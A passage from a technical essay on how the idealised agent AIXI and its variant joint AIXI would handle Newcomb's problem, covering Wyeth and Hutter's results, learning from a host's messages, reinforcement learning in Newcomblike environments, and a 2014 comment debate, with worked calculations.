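Leike and Hutter also have a prior under which AIXI, if it lives for a fixed number of cycles, has no preference between actions. The reference machine reads one extra bit for each cycle at the start of every program, and if the bit is 1, it swaps the two actions before passing them on. Both bit values have equal weight. If AIXI makes only one decision, "one box" and "both boxes" are therefore swapped in half the weight of Follows-choice, and either action pays ($1,000,000 + $1,000)/2 = $500,500 on average.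 The same averaging happens in every other program, so every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime in cycles. One could say the same of a machine that gives half its weight to a hell for agents that deviate. Leike and Hutter mention that extra exploration can alleviate the problem. Because ν predicts a reward of 0 after a deviation, a single deviation that brings a reward is enough to refute it. But if the hell is real, an agent that deviates can never leave it.

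### What Wyeth and Hutter prove about joint AIXI

Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts, so they can represent the link between choice and contents that AIXI's environments leave out. Researchers have generally assumed that such an agent fails for other reasons. Wyeth and Hutter began their work because Wyeth could find no solid proof that AIXI-like agents fail when they are part of the world they model. Their results follow from a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence.

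The test environment is simple: the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule on some infinite sequence of actions. The probability it gives to the correct next reward doesn't converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls towards zero.

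AIXI's own mixture can't fail this way. The copying environment is one of its programs, and if that program is 10 bits long, AIXI gives the whole sequence of correct rewards a probability of at least 1/1,024, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI's mixture doesn't "dominate" AIXI's, meaning that for any fixed fraction, however small, joint AIXI gives some history less than that fraction of the probability AIXI gives it. They conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either, which would mean that joint AIXI sometimes predicts far better.

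The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. The harmful sequence of actions must be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter show only that one exists. They consider the worst case because joint AIXI is uncomputable, so its actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, and it is hard to guarantee anything about those actions. But an agent in use would choose its own actions, and it might never choose the harmful ones. Whether joint AIXI behaves well under its own policy remains open.

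The failure also depends on the fact that the probabilities Solomonoff's prior gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them at every step to add up to 1 makes the predictor's probability for the correct next percept converge to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, though that question is also open. They would also like a guarantee of fast learning, like the one AIXI has for the actions it actually takes.

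These theorems are relevant to whether joint AIXI could learn hypotheses like "full" and "empty", which the argument for its one-boxing in Newcomb's problem took as given. None of them involves a predictor, so they neither support nor undermine the one-boxing itself. Joint AIXI is also uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain an Omega that runs it exactly, only one that forecasts it approximately.

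Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that lies between those of the two agents. Its hypotheses predict whole histories, as joint AIXI's do, but their weights depend only on how well they predicted the percepts, so the agent's actions don't themselves change the weights. This mixture dominates the other two, and Wyeth and Hutter remark that it seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT.

In Newcomb's problem, AIXI's answer depends on how the theorist divides up the hypotheses. If "full" and "empty" are separate hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.5, the agent's action doesn't change those weights, so it takes both boxes, as CDT would. If a single hypothesis covers both cases, as one world that could have turned out either way, the agent conditions on its action within that hypothesis and takes one box, as EDT would. Solomonoff's prior gives weight to both the separate hypotheses and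 the combined one, and a weight of just over 0.1% on the combined one is enough for the agent to take one box.

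## Telling the agent through its observations

A theorist who can't write Newcomb's problem into AIXI's model could try explaining it to AIXI, as a host would to a human player. Suppose AIXI's observations come from a camera pointed at a screen, and the host types the rules on the screen. AIXI then receives a string of symbols, but its definition has no step for interpreting the string as a description of anything. The string is one more percept, which only some of the programs in its model output.

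Such a string can become informative with experience. A traveller who doesn't speak the language may notice that one announcement at the station always comes before a late train. After that, she expects a delay when she hears it, but she still learns nothing from an announcement she has never heard before. AIXI starts out in her position with every language, including the host's.

### How a message becomes credible

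An invented example shows how much experience this can take. In each round, the host types "left" or "right", and then one of two lamps lights up. AIXI's two hypotheses are Honest, under which the lamp the host named always lights up, and Coin, under which it lights up half the time. The program for Honest is 20 bits longer because it needs a rule connecting the words to the lamps. Honest therefore starts with 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of Coin's weight.

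A correct message has probability 1 under Honest and 1/2 under Coin, so each one doubles the odds in favour of Honest. After 20 correct messages, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the record is under Honest than under Coin) is 2^20, which exactly cancels the penalty for length.

| Correct messages so far | Odds of Honest to Coin | Probability that the next message is correct |
|---|---|---|
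| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 50.00005% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 50.05% |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 30 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.95% |

A single wrong message eliminates Honest. Real hosts make typing errors, so in practice AIXI would come to rely on a slightly longer program that allows for them.

The example works because AIXI can check every message against a lamp. If the host now types "a predictor has already filled the box", AIXI has to judge a claim about a box from the host's record on lamps. Suppose that in one program, Honest, everything the host types is true, while in another, Selective, the host is right about lamps and unreliable about everything else. Both programs make the same predictions about lamps, so more rounds with lamps won't change their relative weights. If Selective is 8 bits longer than Honest, its weight stays at 1/256 of Honest's however many of these rounds follow.

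If the host has also been right about doors, coins and the weather, that record rules out more programs like Selective, but it can never rule out those that make an exception only for the next topic. How much AIXI trusts the host on a new topic therefore depends on how many bits such an exception adds to a program, and a misleading prior can make that number small.

### Differences that no observation can reveal

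Some statements can't get through even from a host AIXI trusts completely. Suppose two programs ν and ρ give the same probability to every sequence of percepts for every sequence of actions. After any history, the ratio of their weights is

[w(ν) / w(ρ)] × [ν(percepts ‖ actions) / ρ(percepts ‖ actions)] = w(ν) / w(ρ)

The second factor is always 1, so the ratio never moves from its initial value.

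For example, one program might contain the full box with the trapdoor under it, and another might contain an empty box with a chute that delivers the money if the player takes only that box. If AIXI can never look under or above the box, both programs output the same percepts whatever AIXI does. The host could type "it's a trapdoor", but a program with a chute can output that sentence just as well. AIXI could learn when the host types it and what usually follows without gaining any more reason to believe there is a trapdoor.

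This doesn't reduce AIXI's rewards, because the two programs also predict the same reward for every action. But a theorist may care about the difference. To convince AIXI through observation that the predictor filled the box before the choice, the theorist has to find a course of action whose percepts would differ if that were false.

The agent's hypotheses determine what counts as a difference. Wyeth and Hutter show how to turn an environment into a hypothesis about whole histories by adding almost any probabilities for the agent's actions. Two such hypotheses could have identical payouts but give one-boxing different probabilities, 90% in the first and 10% in the second. For AIXI they are the same environment. Joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict its own actions, can tell them apart by watching what it does. If it takes one box in nine of ten games, the odds shift by a factor of 9^8, about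 43 million, in favour of the first.

### Actions the agent never takes

Programs may also differ only in what they predict for actions the agent doesn't take. The agent could tell such programs apart only by trying those actions, which AIXI may never do, as in the example with two buttons.

Suppose AIXI has taken both boxes in every game so far and received $1,000 each time. This record rules out Always-full, under which it would have received $1,001,000 each time. Always-empty and Follows-choice both predicted every payout, so their relative weights haven't changed. They differ only in what happens if AIXI takes one box, which it has never done.

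Let c be the share of Follows-choice, with Always-empty holding the rest, and let n be the number of games still to play. If AIXI tries one box and the box is empty, it loses $1,000 and goes back to taking both. If the box is full, it gains $999,000 in this game and in every later one. Trying one box is worthwhile if

c > 1 / (999n + 1)

With one game left, c has to exceed one in a thousand, but with a thousand games left, about one in a million is enough. AIXI is therefore much more willing to find out when many games remain. If c is below the threshold, though, playing more games of the same kind won't change its choice, and the threshold only rises as the games run out.

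The host might type "one box pays a million" so that AIXI doesn't have to find this out for itself. AIXI's only evidence for the host's honesty would then be the statements it could check. If it has always pulled a red lever and never a blue one, it has checked only the host's statements about the red lever. A program in which the host is right about the red lever and wrong about the blue one is consistent with everything AIXI has observed. AIXI will believe the host about the blue lever to the extent that a program in which the host is right about both levers is shorter.

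### Repetition and play money

The host could let the agent play the game many times instead of describing it. People who discuss AIXI often claim that any reinforcement learner (a program that improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by rewards) will then soon take one box. It doesn't need to know anything about predictors, because it tries both actions, finds that one pays about a million and the other about a thousand, and sticks with the better one.

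Others object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. A player who expects more games can influence the next forecast by resolving beforehand to take one box. The dispute between CDT and EDT concerns a player who no longer has that opportunity.

How much this matters depends on how the predictor works. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* discusses a predictor who uses the player's behaviour in one round to forecast the next. Taking both boxes then makes the player lose a million later, so nobody disputes that taking one box is reasonable.

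Suppose, for instance, that the predictor always expects the player to repeat her last choice, that the opaque box is full in the first of ten games, and that she knows all this. If she takes both boxes every time, she collects $1,001,000 once and $1,000 nine times, for a total of $1,010,000. If she takes one box every time, she collects $10,000,000. A follower of CDT takes one box in the first nine games and both in the last, for $10,001,000. She gives up $1,000 in each of the first nine games because doing so causes the opaque box to be full in the next game, not because she has come to agree with EDT.

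Play money raises a different difficulty, because Newcomb's problem assumes that the player prefers a million dollars to a thousand, and she may not care about a million worthless tokens. People do compete hard for tokens, so practice games might still work for a human. For AIXI, tokens that raise its reward are equivalent to real money, which makes the practice games real games. If the tokens don't raise its reward, AIXI has no reason to prefer a full box during practice, though it may still learn which observation follows which action.

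The claim is too broad even as a prediction about repeated games. In the ten-game example, a learner that compares only immediate payouts would notice that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whether its last choice was one box or both.

### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, worked out what common learning methods do when the environment responds to the policy. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, those probabilities also depend directly on the policy. It consists of

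- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, π), which gives the next state at random;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), also random, where s′ is the next state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which reduces the value of later rewards.

A policy π here gives the probability of each action in each state, and doesn't otherwise depend on the history. T and R have values even for actions that π never takes. Bell and colleagues mostly consider continuous processes, in which a small change in the policy makes only a small change in T and R. They think continuity is realistic, because a predictor who can't extract exact probabilities from an agent's source code can still estimate them by running the code repeatedly.

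Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and smaller prizes, 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the policy takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability q. On average,

one box pays 10q

both boxes pay 10q + 5

the policy as a whole earns q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

| q | One box pays | Both boxes pay | The policy earns |
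|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But in every row of the table, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so random exploration can mislead the agent here as it did with the larger prizes.

### Ratifiable policies

Some philosophers hold that a decision is rational only if it is ratifiable, meaning that the acts it leads to are the best ones given that the agent has made it. Bell and colleagues adapt this idea by treating the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same expected reward, even if an action it never takes would have a higher expected reward.

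In Newcomb's problem, only "always take both boxes" is strongly ratifiable. "Always take one box" is weakly ratifiable because it takes just one action.

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the expected reward for each action in each state, update the estimate after every reward, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, the agent can settle only on a policy that is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. If the agent settled on taking one box but still occasionally took both, its estimates would approach 10 for one box and 15 for both, so it would switch.

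This argument does not apply to an agent that stops trying the other action. Its final policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, so it can take one box forever, as long as it never again finds out what taking both boxes would pay.

Every continuous process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is already waiting in the city where he expects the man to be. If Death knows the man's policy but not the outcome of his coin toss, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An agent that always favours one action, apart from occasional exploration, can never settle on this policy.

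A softmax agent can learn to randomise between actions. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(estimate/β), where β is a "temperature" that falls over time, so early choices are nearly random and later ones favour the action with the higher estimate. Bell and colleagues simulated such agents in a version of the problem where meeting Death is worth 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus, and escaping is worth 10. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The agents found it reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax agent almost surely never settles on any policy.

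In Newcomb's problem, a softmax agent with accurate estimates expects 5 more reward from taking both boxes than from taking one, whatever its policy. It therefore takes one box with probability 1/(1 + e^(5/β)), which is about 27% at β = 5 and 0.7% at β = 1. As β falls, the agent learns to take both boxes, and its average reward falls towards the worst in the table.

### An unsettled policy that mostly takes one box

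These theorems show only that if a learner keeps exploring, its policy cannot settle on one box. The learner need not end up taking both boxes, because a learner whose policy never settles can still take one box nearly all the time, as a hypothetical record shows.

Suppose a learner rates each action by its average payoff so far, and takes the lower-rated action in 1% of games, chosen at random. It has taken one box in 1,000 games, for an average of 9.9. It has taken both boxes in 11 games, of which five paid 15 and six paid 5, for an average of 9.55. The learner therefore prefers one box.

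The next time the learner explores by taking both boxes, the opaque box is almost certainly full, and the learner gets 15. Its average payoff for taking both boxes rises to 10, so it now prefers to take both. But the predictor reads the new policy and almost certainly leaves the opaque box empty. The learner gets 5 in the next game, the average drops to 9.62, and it goes back to taking one box until it next explores. Overall, it takes one box in about 98% of games and earns about 9.9 per game.

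A second learner follows the same rule in the same environment but begins with a long run of taking both boxes. Its average reward for taking both is near 5. When it tries one box, it usually gets nothing, so it keeps taking both.

Bell and colleagues also prove theorems about the share of games in which an agent takes each action in the long run, as exploration gradually dies out. Two actions can both keep a share above zero only if always taking one gives the same reward as always taking the other. In Newcomb's problem these rewards are 10 and 5, so if the shares settle, the agent must take the same action in practically all games, and the theorems allow it to be either one.

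### What the forecast has to match

The claim that reinforcement learners take one box does hold for another kind of predictor. If the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, even when the agent chooses at random, the reward function no longer depends on the policy and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. With 99% accuracy and the prizes above, taking one box earns 9.9 on average and taking both earns 0.01 × 10 + 5 = 5.1. A learner that tries each action often enough will settle on taking one box.

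Bell and colleagues acknowledge that most statements of Newcomb's problem are of this kind, but they think the other kind is more realistic for AI systems. Someone with a program's source code can work out how often it will choose each action, but may be unable to foresee an individual random choice.

So whether repetition leads to one-boxing depends on whether the predictor foresees the learner's experiments. If he does, the learner finds out what each action would pay as a regular choice; otherwise, it finds out what surprising him pays. Even where repetition leads to one-boxing, the trapdoor explains the record of payouts as well as the predictor does.

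One remedy is to let the agent assign values to policies instead of actions. It could take one box for a hundred games and then both boxes for a hundred, with the predictor reading its policy afresh each time. It would find that taking one box averages 10 and taking both averages 5, and choose to take one. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the best average among those they consider. They also mention neural networks that estimate the expected reward as a function of the policy, but say it is not yet clear how practical these are.

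In the later paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) build an agent that compares policies. They start from infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't include an exact description of the world. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

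In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and forecasts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The average reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

which increases with p if α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. In simulations, the agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it.

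Aryal and colleagues wrote the payouts and the predictor's accuracy into the agent's world model, so its one-boxing doesn't show that an agent can learn Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box because it calculates what each policy would earn against a predictor who reads policies. It knows the whole structure of the problem, so worst-case reasoning plays no part.

Their experiments on uncertainty use slot machines and have no predictor. In one, the first machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change in every round for unknown reasons. The agent plays the second machine, which guarantees it at least 0.4 on average. It keeps doing so even if the first machine has been paying better for a long time, because none of its hypotheses connects past rounds with the next one. If its hypotheses about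 the host's messages were of this kind, it would doubt the next message as much after twenty correct messages as it did at the start.

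## Whether evidence can convince AIXI that it faces Newcomb's problem

Even if AIXI trusts its host and has as much evidence about the predictor as any human player could want, it isn't obvious whether it will take one box or two. Pseudonymous commenters argued about this at length in the 2014 discussion of Soares's essay on Newcomblike problems. The commenter lackofcheese held that a well-informed AIXI takes both boxes. V_V held that it takes one if it is really convinced of the predictor's accuracy, and private_messaging held that it can at least learn to take one.

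### The argument for two boxes

The argument that lackofcheese gave has four steps:

1. The player in Newcomb's problem has strong evidence that Omega has already filled the box or left it empty, so AIXI must have that evidence too.
2. AIXI learns extremely well. Given this evidence, it puts nearly all its weight on programs in which the contents don't depend on its next action.
3. AIXI tries out both actions in every program. In each of these programs, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
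4. AIXI therefore takes both boxes.

A competent Omega can follow these steps and will leave the box empty, so AIXI gets $1,000. According to lackofcheese, AIXI fails here in the same way that CDT does. Omega can also reason about the formula that produces AIXI's action, and an agent that took this into account would take one box and get the million.

Nobody in the discussion rejected the first step, though V_V pointed out that AIXI would need to learn English before it could use an explanation, and that its choice might then depend on its history and its reference machine. In reply, lackofcheese said that whoever poses the problem has to give AIXI the background a human player would have. The main disagreement is about the second and third steps.

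### V_V's calculation

V_V listed what could happen next: AIXI takes one box or both, and the opaque box turns out to be full or empty. (There is also a fifth case for everything else, such as the appearance of a pink elephant, which V_V neglects because AIXI knows some physics by now.) Write P(one, full) for the weight of the programs in which AIXI takes one box and finds it full, and similarly for the other cases. V_V's expected rewards are

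EV(one box) = $1,000,000 × P(one, full) / [P(one, full) + P(one, empty)]

EV(both boxes) = [$1,001,000 × P(both, full) + $1,000 × P(both, empty)] / [P(both, full) + P(both, empty)]

If AIXI believes that Omega is accurate, P(one, full) is far larger than P(one, empty), and P(both, empty) is far larger than P(both, full), so one-boxing has the higher expected reward. V_V added that if AIXI's weights aren't like this, then by definition it hasn't had enough evidence.

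In reply, lackofcheese said that Omega's accuracy concerns the action AIXI takes, not the one it might have taken. If AIXI is sure that the box is empty and takes both boxes, then, as it expected, it gets $1,000 and Omega's forecast is right. AIXI can therefore be certain of Omega's accuracy without expecting a million dollars from one-boxing. V_V objected that an AIXI that was sure the box was full would also take both, so its model would very probably have been wrong. Here lackofcheese agreed, but thought that AIXI couldn't do better. In the correct model, AIXI's formula causes both its action and Omega's forecast, and no program AIXI considers has that structure.

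V_V's appeal to a definition also leads to a false conclusion about a philosopher who follows CDT. She may know all the rules, trust Omega's record completely, and still take both boxes. By V_V's standard she needs more evidence, but no evidence would change her mind.

### Two different agents

In Hutter's definition of AIXI, the programs take AIXI's actions as input. V_V had assumed that they run without input and produce whole histories, including AIXI's actions. AIXI would then keep the programs that match its history so far and look at how they continue. When lackofcheese pointed out the difference, V_V conceded it but didn't think it mattered to the argument.

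An example with invented weights shows that it matters a great deal. In the example, Omega is right 99% of the time and the agent takes one box with probability 0.3.

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0.007 | 0.693 |

V_V's formula compares the entries within a row. The box is full with probability 0.297/0.3 = 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.007/0.7 = 0.01 given two-boxing. The expected rewards are the usual $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

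AIXI has no such table, because it doesn't assign probabilities to its own actions. If each of its programs fixes the box's contents, AIXI has only the column totals, a probability of 0.304 that the box is full and 0.696 that it is empty. It expects $304,000 from taking one box and $305,000 from taking both, so it takes both.

The agent V_V described is joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter defined eleven years later. Like V_V's formula, joint AIXI divides by the probability of the action. AIXI generally can't adopt the resulting environment as a hypothesis, because it considers only environments that a computer can approximate from below. A computer can approximate joint AIXI's mixture in this way, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this isn't true of the environment that results from dividing.

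So V_V and lackofcheese both calculated correctly, but for different agents. V_V makes the evidential argument for one-boxing, and lackofcheese makes the dominance argument that Everitt and colleagues give for CDT. V_V's conclusion holds only if joint AIXI has learned weights like those in the table. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says that Wyeth and Hutter use joint AIXI to illustrate failures of this approach and don't recommend it as a good agent.

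This doesn't settle the argument with private_messaging, who accepted that the actions are inputs and still thought that AIXI could take one box.

### Reading the action from the start

According to private_messaging, three kinds of program are relevant: Always-full, in which the box is full; Always-empty, in which it is empty; and Follows-choice, in which AIXI's action determines the contents. Although lackofcheese accepted this list, they thought that Omega must be a fraud or a magician in Follows-choice, because the action directly causes the contents and there is no prediction.

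private_messaging disagreed for two reasons. The first is that AIXI has to learn which parts of the world it controls, such as that its output goes to a motor controller and moves a robot arm. In the same way, it could learn that its output goes through a predictor and fills a box. If its camera showed the box and never the arm, it would learn to control the box.

The second is about determinism. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and somebody goes to the shop today. The state of the universe at the Big Bang already settled that she would. If she had stayed at home, the universe would have had to begin differently under the same laws. A predictor who knew the initial state could work out her trip in advance, and nobody would call this backward causation. Similarly, a program that takes AIXI's action as input can treat the action as part of the initial state. Omega reads that part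 of the state first, and the same part later moves the robot.

lackofcheese objected to this by citing the chronological condition. If the action were part of the initial state, it could affect what AIXI observes before it acts, which the condition forbids in AIXI's programs. The program would have to show the action to Omega while hiding every trace of it from AIXI. private_messaging replied that the problem itself requires this, because the box is opaque. But an opaque box hides only the money, so a player may still study how Omega works and infer what it has probably done.

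private_messaging once suggested that excluding programs that read an action before outputting the earlier observations would make AIXI follow CDT. The chronological condition already keeps the earlier observations independent of the action, but follows-choice still satisfies this condition because, as V_V noted, AIXI sees the box's contents only after it has chosen.

### An allowance of ten bits

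The answer then depends on how much weight AIXI gives to Follows-choice. The commenters argued about whether that program is too complex, but none of them calculated the limit. The following calculation is not theirs.

Let c again be the share of Follows-choice, with Always-full and Always-empty holding the rest. One-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so AIXI takes one box only when c is above 0.001. If Follows-choice needs d more bits than its rivals, meaning that its weight is 2^(−d) times their combined weight, then c = 1/(1 + 2^d).

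| Extra bits | c | One-boxing minus two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.03% | +$29,303 |
| 9 | 0.195% | +$949 |
| 10 | 0.098% | −$24 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | −$999 |

A penalty of 10 bits is enough to make AIXI take both boxes, unless some evidence makes up for it. For comparison, a single letter in ordinary computer text takes 8 bits. The penalty needed also depends on the prizes. In a version that private_messaging brought up for another purpose, the transparent box holds $999,999, and c would have to exceed 99.9999% for AIXI to take only the opaque box.

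When lackofcheese predicted a heavy penalty for such programs, private_messaging guessed that the penalty was under a hundred bits and said that AIXI could easily overcome it. A webcam supplies hundreds of bits in a fraction of a second, and a die roll supplies about 2.58. But these bits help only if the competing programs predict them differently. If a die lands on four, Follows-choice and Always-empty both lose 2.58 bits, so their relative weights don't change.

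### Programs that wait, search or stop

Other commenters looked for programs in which Omega's success would seem less like magic. One of them, nshepperd, proposed a program that does not compute the box's contents until something depends on them, a postponed calculation that programmers call a thunk. The program computes Omega's walk across the room, its speech and the closed lid, but leaves the contents undetermined. When AIXI's action arrives, the program sets the contents to match.

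Another of nshepperd's programs uses proofs instead of simulating the world step by step. It contains axioms that describe the physical world without the AIXI machine, and it adds AIXI's actions as further axioms about the wires that carry its commands. To produce the next bit of AIXI's input, it searches for a proof that the bit is 1 or that it is 0, and outputs whichever it proves first. nshepperd thought this program was fairly simple, and it would let AIXI's decision control the box's contents.

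Whether adding the axiom "AIXI takes both boxes" implies that the box is empty depends on the other axioms. If the laws of physics and the initial state already imply that the box is full, the new axiom can't change that. To derive an empty box, the theorist would have to leave the contents open and add an axiom that Omega's forecast is correct. If the axioms imply both a full box and a correct forecast, then taking both boxes contradicts them, so everything becomes provable and the program outputs whatever it proves first.

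V_V proposed two more programs. The first, like Full-or-stop, fixes a forecast of AIXI's action and runs forever without output if AIXI does something else. The second makes two copies of the world when Omega prepares the box, one with a full box and one with an empty box. It runs both until AIXI acts, then discards the copy in which Omega was wrong. This gives the same payoffs as Follows-choice, but in the surviving copy Omega filled the box or left it empty before AIXI acted. The two copies must look the same to AIXI until it acts. If Omega hums whenever it puts money in a box, the program has to output humming or silence before AIXI's action determines which copy to keep.

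According to lackofcheese, all of these were needlessly complicated. An axiom that Omega is always right doesn't replace any part of the program, which must still account for Omega's walking, talking and thinking. It becomes more complicated still if Omega is right only 99% of the time. Lackofcheese also saw no reason for AIXI to prefer a program that stops when the forecast fails, since it is longer than the same program without that instruction.

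V_V replied that the extra length is a small constant, since "if the forecast differs from the action, loop forever" takes few bits to write, and that a constant amount of evidence makes up for it.

This reply fails for the program that stops. An otherwise identical program without the stopping instruction outputs the same percepts as long as AIXI acts as forecast, so no evidence favours either. If AIXI ever acts against the forecast, the stopping program outputs nothing, and the next percept eliminates it. Evidence can therefore never raise the stopping program's weight relative to the other's. If the instruction adds 20 bits to the program's length, its weight will never be more than a millionth of the other's.

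The reply works better for the programs that wait for the action or keep two copies of the world, because in a series of games they get every payout right whatever AIXI does. A program that fixes the contents in advance has to predict AIXI's choices, and may need up to one extra bit for each choice it can't predict. A hundred games that each required an extra bit would offset a hundred-bit disadvantage for the other programs. But AIXI plays Newcomb's problem only once, so any evidence before its choice has to come from somewhere else.

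### A thousand other players

The demonstration that lackofcheese proposed supplies such evidence. Omega explains the rules to AIXI, sets up AIXI's two boxes, and then lets it watch a thousand other games. In each game, AIXI sees Omega put the money in the box or leave it out, then sees the player come in, hear the rules, choose, and find the result. Omega predicts correctly every time, or 999 times if one prefers. AIXI's own boxes stay in view and untouched until its turn to choose, after the other games.

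Both sides agreed that AIXI would learn a lot from a thousand games. If about half the players take one box, in no obvious order, a list of their choices takes about 1,000 bits, and a separate list of the boxes' contents takes another 1,000. A program that derives both lists from one source saves the second 1,000 bits, as private_messaging observed, so AIXI will certainly conclude that forecasts and choices are connected. A single wrong forecast barely matters, since recording which game it occurred in takes only about 10 bits.

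It is less clear what AIXI should expect in its own game, because two rules fit everything it has seen. Under the first, Omega examines the player, forecasts the player's choice by some method and fills the box accordingly. Under the second, the contents match whatever the player goes on to do. Both rules predict the other players' games equally well, so the demonstration can't change their relative weights, however long it is. In AIXI's own game, the first rule fixes the contents before AIXI acts, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better, while under the second rule one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

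AIXI therefore favors the shorter rule, and here the demonstration supports lackofcheese's argument. AIXI watched the money go into the boxes before the players came in. To output those pictures, a program has to settle early what each player will do. It can run ahead its simulations of the other players, but it can't do this for AIXI, whose action comes from outside the program. The second rule therefore needs a special instruction to leave the contents open when the player is AIXI. lackofcheese calls this "an unnecessary complexity penalty", and the instruction would have to fit into the allowance of about ten bits. Evidence that Omega fills the boxes in advance thus makes it harder for AIXI to believe that its own box will match its choice.

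Another doubt, from private_messaging, is that someone who watched software predict simple programs whose code she could read wouldn't conclude that it could predict her, and AIXI differs from the other players even more than she differs from those programs. According to lackofcheese, a player who doubts that Omega can predict her isn't facing Newcomb's problem. That is fair, but it means that a thousand games with computable players may not be enough to make AIXI, which is uncomputable, face Newcomb's problem. The doubt doesn't favour one-boxing either, because if AIXI thinks that Omega chose the contents of the opaque box by a method that doesn't work on AIXI, taking both boxes is still $1,000 better.

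lackofcheese added a lottery to address the worry that AIXI's special treatment invites odd explanations. Every player has a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing such a demonstration, and Omega draws the number in the open. The 965th player that AIXI watches wins, and watches a thousand games before choosing. AIXI sees those games too, so it has seen 2,000 correct forecasts by its own turn. One of them was about the lottery winner, which is some evidence that watching a thousand games doesn't spoil Omega's forecasts, though it comes from a single player who, unlike AIXI, is computable.

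### Games in which AIXI has reasons to vary

private_messaging admitted that it is hard to construct an environment in which AIXI learns about the predictor, then offered one. AIXI lives in a house with $100 and gets a reward in every cycle in which the house contains at least a dollar. Omega visits repeatedly, and the contents of the opaque box match AIXI's choice every time. At first AIXI takes both boxes and spends the $1,000 on a stronger door, for fear that burglars will rob the house and burn it down. While it waits for the door, it doesn't want to attract thieves, so it takes only the opaque box, expecting little, and finds a million dollars. Later it has safes and offshore accounts and wants money again.

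The odd details make AIXI's preferences change between games, so it sometimes takes one box and sometimes both. Follows-choice can then gain weight relative to programs that fix the contents. If AIXI took both boxes in every game, Always-empty would predict every payout without any extra code, and AIXI would learn nothing about one-boxing.

Two objections came from lackofcheese. The first is that an agent isn't facing Newcomb's problem in games where it doesn't want the million. That is true, but evidence from those games could still affect its choice in a later game where it does. The second is that a program can't simply read "the action". It has to pick out the right actions, say the 5th, 67th and 166th, so it needs a subroutine that recognises Omega's games. But the subroutine adds to the program's length only once, and after enough games it saves more length than it adds.

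A more serious rival is a program in which Omega predicts AIXI's choice from the state of the house. If the new door hasn't arrived, Omega predicts one box. This program also predicts the payouts without a separate bit for each game, and under it, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. Follows-choice gains probability relative to this program only in games where AIXI makes a choice that its circumstances don't reveal.

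### What the two sides still dispute

Setting joint AIXI aside, part of the disagreement is about the length of programs that nobody has written, and the answer depends on AIXI's reference machine. On most machines that seem natural, an instruction to treat AIXI's action as an exception probably takes more than ten bits, in which case lackofcheese is right about a single game. But a theorist may choose a reference machine on which the instruction is very short, and on that machine the same demonstration leaves AIXI one-boxing.

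The remaining question is what AIXI would have to believe for its choice to count as a choice in Newcomb's problem. If AIXI takes one box because of Follows-choice, lackofcheese would say that it has mistaken Omega for a magician, while private_messaging would say that this is how AIXI would represent a correct forecast. nshepperd says that lackofcheese's argument works if AIXI's hypotheses are explicit simulations of physics, and that whether a program with blank contents meets the problem's conditions is a matter of definition.

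Both private_messaging and lackofcheese noticed the same gap in AIXI's model, but they drew opposite lessons from it. In private_messaging's view, AIXI is free of a human prejudice because it doesn't identify with the formula in the robot any more than with the formula in Omega. But lackofcheese replied that AIXI doesn't identify with the formula at all.

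## Linking the things named in a statement to the agent's model

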